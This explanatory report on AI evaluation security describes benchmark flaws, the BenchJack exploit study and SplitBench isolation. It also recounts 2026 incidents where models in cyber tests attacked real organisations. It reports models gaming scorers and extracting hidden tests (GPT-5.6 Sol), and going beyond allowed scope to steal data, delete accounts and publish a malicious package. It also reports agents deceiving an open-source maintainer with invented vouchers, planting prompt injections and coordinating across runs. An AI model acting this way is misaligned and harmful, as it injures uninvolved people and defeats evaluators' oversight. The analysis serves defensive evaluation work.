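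Open-source harnesses differ in how much of a benchmark is a program. *LM Evaluation Harness*, the documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, describes a task as mainly a configuration file with templates that turn each record into a prompt. This gives a benchmark's author less power than an Inspect task file, which is a program. But agents used a template to run commands at Hugging Face, so a configuration file is safe only if the template system restricts what template expressions can do.

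The two tools also differ in where the model runs. Inspect usually connects to the model at a network address, while lm-evaluation-harness can load a Hugging Face model directly. If the user allows remote code, code from the model's repository runs on the evaluator's machine.

### When a parser runs the model's answer

A harness can also execute text that its developers meant to treat as data. This happened in promptflow-evals, a Microsoft package for scoring applications built on language models. *promptflow-evals is vulnerable to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2025), an advisory from the security company Aikido, describes the flaw and how it was fixed.

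A model uses a tool by writing a tool call, for example the name of a search function and a list of search terms. The evaluation package receives the call as text and must convert it to data before checking it. Versions 0.3.0 to 0.3.4 of promptflow-evals did this with eval, a Python function that runs text as a program. It converts the text of an ordinary list into that list, but it also executes any command in the text with the permissions of whoever is running the evaluation. This weakness is a form of code injection, and it crosses the boundary between a model's output and the evaluation process.

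Version 0.3.5 replaced eval with a parser that accepts only plain values such as numbers, text and lists. It also fixed a flaw that let crafted messages add unauthorised roles to the chat history, which could make text from one participant appear to come from another.

Aikido rates the problem as high risk but reports no attacks that used it. Finding it would have taken little expertise. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that reviewers can detect this kind of flaw by searching the evaluator's source code for the function's name.

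### Full marks without solving the task

To grade a program, a harness usually has to run it. The program can then change anything its environment allows, including the test files, the test runner and the results report. If the scorer trusts that report, the model can in effect set its own score. The boundary at risk is between the sandbox and the scorer, and the program can cross it without escaping to the internet or the host.

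Wang and colleagues at UC Berkeley built a tool called BenchJack to find out how many benchmarks have this problem. BenchJack directs a coding agent through an audit. The agent maps where a benchmark's evaluator handles data that a model controls, then looks for eight classes of flaw, which the researchers derived from past incidents. It then tries to build a working exploit that gets the highest possible score without solving any task. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and can use only information and actions that a model would have during a normal run.

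BenchJack audited ten benchmarks containing more than 8,000 tasks in total. It found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary too much for one exploit to cover them all.

These scores were most often possible because the model and the evaluator shared an environment, or because the evaluator relied on output that the model could influence. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software repair tasks, had the second flaw, since a submitted patch could include a file that changed the reported result of every test.

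Counting flaws is a poor way to judge a benchmark's security. BenchJack found relatively few isolation failures, but one could expose every task in a benchmark. Errors in scoring logic were more common but harder to exploit across many tasks.

The group then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack audited the repaired versions, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Up to three rounds of repairs brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, remained highly exploitable after a round of repairs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks' design, since patching the code can't restore a boundary that the design never included.

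BenchJack mostly measures whether shortcuts are available, using an attacker that can study the benchmark's code in advance, so these results do not mean that 90% or more of published scores are false. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, a 2026 paper on protocol validity, proposes that auditors record separately whether a shortcut was available, what the model did with it, and whether the score is misleading as a result.

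However, models do take shortcuts without being asked. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed SWE-bench score of 81.4%, which got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' histories. They also cite METR's finding that two older models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

### Keeping the expected answers out of reach

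Some benchmarks run the tests in a separate container. This is only a partial remedy, because the new container still has to run the model's code. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) compares how several harnesses and benchmarks handle this. DeepSWE, in the table below, is a set of long software engineering tasks.

| Harness or benchmark | Where the tests run | What the agent's work can still affect |
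|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Usually the sandbox where the agent worked | Files, tools and processes left in the sandbox |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | The agent's container | Everything the tests use in that container |
| METR Task Standard | The agent's container, under a separate user account | The state of the container that the scorer measures |
| SWE-bench | A new container with the agent's patch | The test log from which the harness reads the result |
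| DeepSWE v1.1 | A separate environment with the agent's patch | Any file that the patch adds |

Inspect's scorer runs outside the sandbox, but if it runs tests inside the sandbox, it still relies on the results the sandbox returns. Houlamy and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Zeng and colleagues moved the scorer for Terminal-Bench tasks to a clean container and repeatedly hardened it. The strongest attacker that could read the scorer's code still succeeded in 63% of attempts.

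Houlamy and colleagues propose SplitBench, a design that separates running a test from judging its result. In one of its tasks, the agent must extend a small programming language so that an expression can select every second letter of "abcdef", giving "ace". An ordinary test contains both the expression and the expected result, and reports whether the expression produces that result.

SplitBench instead copies the agent's changes into a fresh environment and sends it only the expression. The environment returns a value, which a trusted program outside compares with "ace". Even if the agent's code has taken over the whole test environment, it still has to return the right value, and with good tests that requires solving the task. Each test, or group of related tests, gets a new environment without network access, so code from one cannot interfere with the next.

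The researchers used AI agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE to this design, at a median cost of about $10 each. The new scorers agreed with the originals on 98.7% of attempts. The researchers then had agents attack the converted tasks with full knowledge of the scoring code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of these attacks. Most of the others succeeded because the original tests were too weak to distinguish a shortcut from a solution, a problem that better isolation cannot fix.

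In another of their comparisons, the original scorers accepted 230 of 429 prepared attacks and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's zero was guaranteed, because the researchers only admitted a converted task if it rejected all of its prepared attacks. The 230 is still useful evidence about the original scorers.

Moving the judgement outside the test environment also creates a new target for attack, because the trusted program has to process data from that untrusted environment. In one early conversion, the program used a number reported by the submission to decide how much memory to reserve, so a submission could have caused a denial of service by exhausting the host's memory.

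SplitBench does not cover misuse of services an agent is allowed to reach, and Houlamy and colleagues give the message board on OpenAI's package proxy as an example. A laboratory would still need separate controls on those services.

Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt a less thorough measure. In October 2026, Harbor, the framework it runs on, added a component that runs submitted code under a restricted user account. The expected answers stay in the same container as the code, so their secrecy depends on file permissions and the kernel. Each task's author must also opt in, so some tasks may not use the component.

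### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating had made one important measurement almost unusable before the Hugging Face attack. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models later involved in the attack. METR expresses a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent harness. In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Both cases are information disclosure across the boundary between the scorer and the sandbox, and keeping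 the tests and source code away from the model's code would probably have prevented them.

The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

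Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not solve the task honestly, which may be wrong. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out left METR without data on several of the long tasks it needed to estimate a high time horizon. The two lower estimates also depend on METR having noticed the cheating.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that a figure of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A figure of 270 hours would mean it could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks, far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

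METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but an outside evaluator had to rely partly on the developer's numbers because its own measurement had failed.

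The wording of the instructions may also have affected the result. METR thinks the prompts in its agent harness and the task descriptions can change how often a model cheats. Clearer rules might therefore produce a more useful score without any change to the scorer, but a model that breaks those rules could still exploit the same weaknesses.

### The CyberGym server that anyone could reach

The attack on Hugging Face also depended on benchmark software that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. Someone had set up a copy of CyberGym on Modal, a cloud computing service, and left it open to the internet. An OpenAI agent exploited the application and gained root access in its container. Missing authentication let the agent cross the boundary from the internet into the application, and code execution let it cross from the application into the container. According to OpenAI, Modal's isolation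 between customers held.

Agents used the container, an abandoned or forgotten test server, to relay requests, reach files and run code inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by Schneier on Security, describes the container as an external launchpad with no direct network path to the company's cluster. But the agents later stole credentials for Hugging Face's virtual private network, which connects approved machines to internal systems. According to OpenAI, they used these credentials to enrol the CyberGym container in that network and get around the protections on Hugging Face's code repositories.

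Doan and Anderson interviewed Jingxuan He, one of the UC Berkeley researchers behind CyberGym and ExploitGym, for *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*. He said that many copies of CyberGym exist because developers set up their own. He didn't know who had set up this copy, but he thought they hadn't secured it properly.

The researchers had expected models to look for shortcuts in ExploitGym and built a mechanism to detect them. In earlier cases, the models had cheated only within the sandbox and the repositories they were given. Jingxuan He said that evaluations must now account for models that leave the intended route, and must use more secure software. He also called for safer programming languages and formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program meets its specification.

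Formal verification could rule out some of the flaws that agents exploited in July, but proving an entire harness correct would be a large project, and the proof would only cover the properties that its writers thought to specify. The CyberGym server had a simpler problem, which was that it did not require a login. Its owner could have added one without changing how the benchmark worked, and this would have kept out an agent without valid credentials. CyberGym's developers could not add a login to a copy they did not run, but they could make authentication the default in the software they distribute.

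## Test environments run by an outside company, Irregular

Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of their test environment, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. It found that its Claude models had attacked three outside organisations, and in August it discovered a fourth case. The models' test environments had an internet connection that Anthropic did not know about, so the models did not have to break out of a sandbox. Irregular, an evaluation vendor, had built the environments. Models from at least two other laboratories had also attacked real systems during Irregular's tests.

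### Who controlled the network and who wrote the prompt

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, according to ComplexDiscovery. It builds capture-the-flag exercises that simulate a company's network and test whether a model can carry out a multi-stage attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical job as thousands of simulations on at least two models, one due for release and one for comparison, completed in about 48 to 72 hours.

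Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic supplied the models for safeguards-off evaluations, though the models kept their safety training. Anthropic told each model in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The tests ran on dedicated infrastructure that could not reach Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data, which protected Anthropic and its customers but not anyone else on the internet.

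The statement about internet access was wrong because misconfigured outbound access left the boundary between the sandbox and the internet open. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular and writes that neither company knew about the open connection until July.

Neither account explains the misunderstanding in detail, but together they suggest how it could have happened. Irregular deliberately gives some exercises controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet, so an engineer there could have mistaken an open connection for an intended part of the exercise. Anyone at Anthropic who read the prompt would have seen the environment described as sealed and could have assumed that Irregular had sealed it. Because Irregular controlled the network and Anthropic controlled the description, each could have left it to the other to check that the two matched.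 Irregular now plans to work with its customers to document each exercise's set-up and assumptions.

### The three attacks that Anthropic disclosed in July

The attack with the most serious impact began with an exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. Irregular usually checks that an invented company name does not belong to a real company or website, but this time it missed a real company's little-known domain. In four runs, the model failed to complete the exercise as intended, searched more widely and found that company's site. It exploited vulnerabilities there, took credentials for the application and its infrastructure, and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data.

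Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) reports that the model modified user records in addition to stealing data. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model deleted a user account, copied users' chat histories, and stopped only when the site's server no longer responded.

Claude Mythos 5 carried out the second attack. During its exercise, the model found a fictional company's instructions for new developers, which told them to install a package that nobody had registered on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Anyone who registered the name could choose what code those developers' machines would run. The weakness was trust in an unclaimed package name, and it crossed the boundary between the public registry and any machine that installs from it. The model spent most of the run trying to get a PyPI account, at one point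 looking for money to pay for a phone number. It then published a malicious package under the unclaimed name.

The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic now believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to get into the company's live database. Like an evaluation harness, the scanner ran untrusted code, and it had left useful credentials within that code's reach.

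An internal research model carried out the third attack. Its assigned target disappeared partway through the run because the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. Runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a run could easily outlast a machine with that limit.

While searching for the target, the model scanned roughly 9,000 others and compromised one company's internet-facing application. It got in using credentials exposed on a debugging page and SQL injection, which lets an outsider's input run as a database command. It downloaded files and left a remote-control script, but stopped after recognising that the system belonged to a real company unconnected with the exercise.

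### What the July review could not see

Anthropic started its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by July 24. It examined 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access and found six affected, four of which were the Opus 4.7 runs. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the attacks.

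The review covered only runs that Anthropic believed could have been online, but the incidents had happened because its beliefs about internet access were wrong. For speed, it also relied on AI agents to search the transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some from runs with internet access that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, about three months before the earliest one it already knew of.

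The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. It recognised that it could no longer solve the task and tried to end the run, but the command failed because Anthropic's own evaluation harness was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times.

Between those attempts, the model explored its surroundings, reached the internet and got into a machine belonging to a third party. It used a password stored in a file there to move from an ordinary account to an administrator's, which is a case of credential exposure. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to access, and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process.

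After this discovery, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, the logs of agents that other agents had started, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

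Anthropic knew about all four incidents before it began searching 481 million transcripts, and it had found the last one because it was preparing files for an outside reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* wrongly reported that Anthropic had needed the search to find the incidents. The search is still useful evidence that there were few other serious cases, because it did not depend on Anthropic's assumptions about which environments were sealed.

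The larger search has limits too. A transcript shows what passed between the model and its tools, so it may not show what happened afterwards on a third party's server. The second stage also relied on one Claude model to judge what another had done, which can fail. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it treated as true the model's statement that everything was simulated. The search did pick out that incident, but a similar error could have hidden a less obvious one.

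### Other laboratories and Irregular's explanation

Some models from Irregular's other customers had attacked the same real website. Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on August 4, together with a separate one in UK government testing. As in Anthropic's tests, the instructions ruled out internet access, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and the model exploited a basic vulnerability in the real site. It also found and used credentials for operating that site. Irregular told OpenAI that it had found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

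Meta also disclosed an attack. According to The Next Web, a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test, and ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular operated the test environment.

Anthropic found a sign of these repeated visits in the Opus 4.7 transcripts. The compromised site already had user accounts with names that a capture-the-flag participant might choose, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had created them. Apparently, models from several laboratories had targeted this small website without its owner knowing that the tests existed.

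Irregular published an account in August saying that all the public disclosures after July 30 concerned the same underlying issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic had written in July that its three incidents each involved a different scenario, and its September assessment adds a fourth. The routes to the internet also differed.

| Model | Exercise | Route to the internet |
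|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Find a user's name in a chat application | Direct connection from the model's container |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Break into a fictional company | Credentials found during the exercise |
| Internal research model | Attack targets behind a gateway | Through target machines that were online |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | A different exercise in the same environment | Same route as the internal research model |

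The two accounts are compatible if Irregular's "issue" is the clash of names. That clash came from one scenario and affected several customers, and Irregular says its post is mainly about that incident. The claim about a single issue also covers only the disclosures made after Anthropic's, so it need not apply to everything Anthropic reported in July. On this reading, however, Irregular has explained the attack on the chat application but not the malicious package, the scan of 9,000 targets, or Anthropic's fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed after Irregular's post.

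If the "issue" is instead the open internet connection, the explanation covers all the incidents, but then the fault cannot have come from a single scenario. A commentary in SC Media interpreted Irregular's statement this broadly, as tracing its customers' disclosures to one problem rather than unrelated failures, but Anthropic's account doesn't support that reading.

If Irregular had only chosen another company name or withdrawn that one exercise, the other routes would have stayed open. A connection test from the model's container would have caught the first route in the table but could have missed the others, which ran through credentials and machines that the model found later. To find every route, a tester would have had to check every machine the model could reach and every credential it could find.

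Irregular writes that it has fixed the problems behind these attacks and has no active issues. The Record quotes a critic, Woodward, who objected that the post gives no dates, no named owners for the fixes and no criteria for verifying them. His objection seems fair, particularly since Irregular had not finished its audit when it gave that assurance.

### Faults on both sides

The Next Web concluded that the problem was in the evaluation supply chain rather than in four independent model failures. A shared vendor explains why several laboratories had the same kind of incident within a few months, but Anthropic's own mistakes also contributed.

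Irregular left the connection open and gave a fictional target a real company's name. Anthropic wrote the inaccurate prompt, did not state which systems were in scope, and ran a harness in which the command for giving up did not work. It also had the January transcript for about three months before the next known attack. If Anthropic had read its own records more closely, it could have found the open connection in time to prevent the other three incidents.

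Anthropic accepts that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner. Irregular points out that such monitoring is difficult because a model in a hacking exercise is supposed to behave like an attacker, so ordinary security tools flag much of its legitimate activity. By Irregular's count, the incidents affected fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

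A simpler check, for any successful connection to a public address, would have avoided much of this difficulty. If an exercise is supposed to have no internet access, such a connection is a fault whatever the model is trying to do, so nobody would need to distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one. The check would not work for exercises that need some internet access, which may be one reason Irregular wants common standards for them.

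In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which included blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company had hardened the systems that held its own assets, and Irregular's environment held little that Anthropic needed to protect.

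Anthropic now treats the repairs as if they were its responsibility alone, and it has set conditions that vendors must meet before they test its models without safeguards. This is a sensible starting point, because the lab decides to remove the safeguards and knows most about what the model can do. But it cannot inspect a vendor's network without the vendor's help, and only the vendor can tell its other customers that they may have the same problem. OpenAI learned of its incident indirectly, as a result of a competitor's review, and SC Media questions whether vendors keep good enough records to identify every past run that used a faulty configuration.

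### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models could reasonably mistake real systems for simulated ones because it had told them they were offline. On August 31, it named a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

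In September, Anthropic withdrew part of its earlier argument. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. The July report already contained a reason for doubt, because Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the website was real and kept attacking it.

Much of the new evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts with small changes. It first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly drawn that conclusion from only 1% during the original run.

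Anthropic then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11% without the added signs. Yet it still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of them, roughly as often as before. This suggests that the attack did not depend only on a mistaken belief that the internet was simulated, since weakening that belief did not make the attack less likely. The model stopped uploading the package by its original route only when it was told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

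The experiments with Opus 4.7 give more support to the July view. In unmodified replays, the model acted against the real website about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A banner prohibiting access reduced the figure to 23%, mostly for actions that only read data, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model apparently treated the site as real but treated attacking it as permitted, a mistake that a clearer prompt could have corrected.

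A rule in the prompt at the start of a long run might not be enough, however. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it of the exercise's scope immediately before a harmful step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The replays began when the model was already heading towards harm, so they do not show how well a rule would have worked from the beginning. But they do suggest that a laboratory should not rely on the prompt alone in a run of more than a thousand actions.

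Giving the model a way to stop seems to be more dependable. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with instructions that allowed it to end a broken task without penalty. In every replay that started around the time its target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns. The early Opus 4.6 model had been inclined to give up even without such instructions. A working way to exit the harness might well have prevented the attack in both incidents.

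The model under test still made a large difference. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The rates themselves mean little, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models that judged the exercise to be fake were right. The gap between models is more informative because they faced the same exercise. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave some tasks that reward a model for accepting failure out of Mythos 5's training, and that this probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

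The July view therefore explains how the models reached the internet, and the August view better explains what they did once there. Anthropic still believes that a properly isolated environment would have prevented all four incidents. Better-behaved models, however, would not have made the open connection safe. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model had stopped on its own. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases.

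Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models and relied heavily on AI graders to classify the results. METR has agreed to investigate independently. The agreement, which Anthropic announced on September 9, lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended.

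As of early November 2026, no METR report on the incidents appears to be public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that this assessment is separate from the investigation of the attacks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the assessment, saying it could help competitors. Transcripts of failed security tests should contain fewer trade secrets, but they also contain details of the organisations that the models attacked. Anthropic has so far released only the Mythos 5 transcript.

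## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with internet access left on

On July 28, 2026, the day after Anthropic notified the organisations its models had attacked, UK AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests were targeting real people. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as it usually did for cybersecurity tests, so they got online without breaking out of the test environment. In Irregular's environments, the internet connection had been open by accident.

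### What the tests measured

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. UK AISI tested seven models on the two ranges, in 122 runs. UK AISI disabled the developers' cyber classifiers because these were safeguards-off evaluations.

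Between July 25 and July 28, agents in 10 of these runs took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test's intended scope. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that nine of the 10 were runs of Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
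| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the number of affected runs is a better guide to how common the behaviour was. For Mythos 5, about one in five runs were affected. That rate may not apply elsewhere, because some runs had faulty prompts and all of them had unusually few restrictions.

### The attack on an open-source project

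In the most serious case, an agent searched the internet for terms related to its task and found a public software project on GitHub, a website where developers share code. It apparently mistook the project for part of the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the two developers the agent then targeted had no connection with the test.

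The agent submitted a change containing malicious code to the project. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. The boundary at risk was between the public, who can propose changes, and the code users install. On most open-source projects, a maintainer guards that boundary by reviewing each proposal. The agent invented people to vouch for its change and pressed a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

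Agents also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. This technique, called prompt injection, works because assistants do not reliably separate the text they read from the commands they follow. According to iTnews, GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six outside network providers and used public services to make its attack tools reachable from the internet. It could do this because the sandbox did not restrict outbound access.

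One Mythos 5 agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. Agents in separate runs at OpenAI had communicated in a similar way, through a shared package proxy rather than a public website. Separate virtual machines don't isolate runs that can all write to the same place outside.

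UK AISI found no real-world harm, although it acknowledges that some actions had limited effects. GitHub had to help remove what the agents left behind, and a member of the public ran some of the malicious code. According to a diagram from the technical report, described in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), that person was suspicious of the code and ran it in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly gained access. UK AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. Those people did not know a test was under way.

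### Why the internet was open

UK AISI gives two reasons for allowing internet access. A capable human attacker would have it, so a test without it might underestimate what a model could do. The agents also needed to download tools. Only the first reason supports anything close to open access, because an agent can download tools from a short list of approved sites or through a package proxy, without creating accounts or sending messages.

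The main limit on the agents was the virtual machine that separated each of them from the rest of UK AISI's infrastructure. It worked, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack UK AISI's systems, but it protected only UK AISI. Willison, a software developer, was surprised that the institute had used no network sandboxing. Given that the classifiers were also off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets.

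The prompts did not tell the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. UK AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the task's scope, a situation similar to the impossible tasks in OpenAI's evaluations. The misconfiguration only partly explains the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the scope in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

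UK AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had recent reasons to do so. According to its list of publications, the institute published a finding on July 21 that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On about the same day, OpenAI disclosed its own incident, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and other models.

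The unsanctioned activity at UK AISI began four days later. That left little time to redesign a cyber range, but postponing the test would have been quicker. UK AISI writes that it did not anticipate the extent and severity of what the agents did. This is plausible for the sustained deception of a real person, which it had not seen before. But it was public knowledge by then that a model in a hacking test might attack an outsider.

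### How UK AISI found the activity and what it changed

On the morning of July 28, UK AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious proposal on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped all runs and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. OpenAI had needed several hours to reach that point on July 19.

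Detection took much longer than the response. The activity began on July 25, and by Willison's account the timeline of the worst run covers more than 34 hours. UK AISI was relying on general security monitoring, which looks for unusual traffic, and had nothing designed to monitor this evaluation as it ran. A connection to GitHub is normal for an agent that is allowed to download tools, so a monitor would have had to examine what the agent was doing there to notice the attack on the maintainer earlier.

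UK AISI then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert readers, and began checking older evaluations for similar behaviour. By early August, it had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews. It also planned an independent review with METR.

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised that, before resuming them, it would control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations in real time, and reconsider how it designs tests and their environments. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that the institute had made all three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency. The institute was ready to resume most of its evaluations that week, though it describes the work as a first phase.

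Under the new policy, cyber tests no longer have internet access by default, and staff must justify giving it to an evaluation. UK AISI was already using fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges, where it asks agents to carry out attacks.

### Accidental and accepted exposure

The public's exposure to Anthropic's models at Irregular was accidental, and a check for connections to public addresses would have revealed it.

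Checking for an internet connection would have been useless at UK AISI, where every run was allowed online. The institute accepted this exposure because it had decided that the benefits outweighed the risk. Isolation cannot be the main control in such a test, because the evaluator has deliberately allowed internet access. The other defences have to separate permitted uses of the connection from harmful ones, which is much harder than detecting whether a connection exists.

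They also have to protect different things. A threat model for an isolated test can concentrate on the evaluator's own machines, keys and results, provided that someone has verified the isolation. Once the test has internet access, the model has to include the people and services that an agent could reach. In July, these included:

- the maintainers of open-source projects and the people who install their software
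- developers whose AI assistants read public text
- GitHub and the network providers where agents opened accounts
- anyone whose contact details an agent could find

Listing them lets the evaluator ask what an agent could do to each one and whether the test needs to allow it. An agent may need to read GitHub, for example, but not post there. If a test does require posting, a person could approve each message before it is sent. Once the evaluator has decided what to allow, restrictions on outbound access can enforce some of these distinctions.

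Threat modelling can legitimately lead an organisation to accept a risk, but that organisation usually bears most of the harm if things go wrong. UK AISI accepted a risk on behalf of people who did not know about it and could not object. The decision also had no expiry date. If it had been limited to named models, someone would have had to justify the risk again when UK AISI wanted to test a more capable one.

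### What the sandboxing guidance covered

UK AISI's August 2025 sandboxing guidance for Inspect had already distinguished between isolating tools, the host machine and the network. Host isolation worked in July, since every agent stayed inside its virtual machine. UK AISI had deliberately relaxed network isolation. Tool limits alone could have done little, because an agent in a hacking exercise needs a command line, and with internet access that lets it do most of what a person can do online.

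The guidance lets evaluators choose how much of each kind of isolation a test needs, so opening the network for a cyber range did not obviously breach it. But none of the three kinds controls what an agent writes to a stranger through a website it is allowed to use, and the agents' worst actions in July were of this type.

UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from March 2026, introduced a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers. In April, UK AISI reported what an agent could learn from inside a sandbox on the institute's research platform. The agent worked out an employee's full name from a username in the network settings. It also retrieved more than a thousand fine-tuned model names and used them to reconstruct a history of the institute's research. This is information disclosure across the boundary between the research platform and the sandbox,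 and it is more serious when the agent can send what it finds to the internet.

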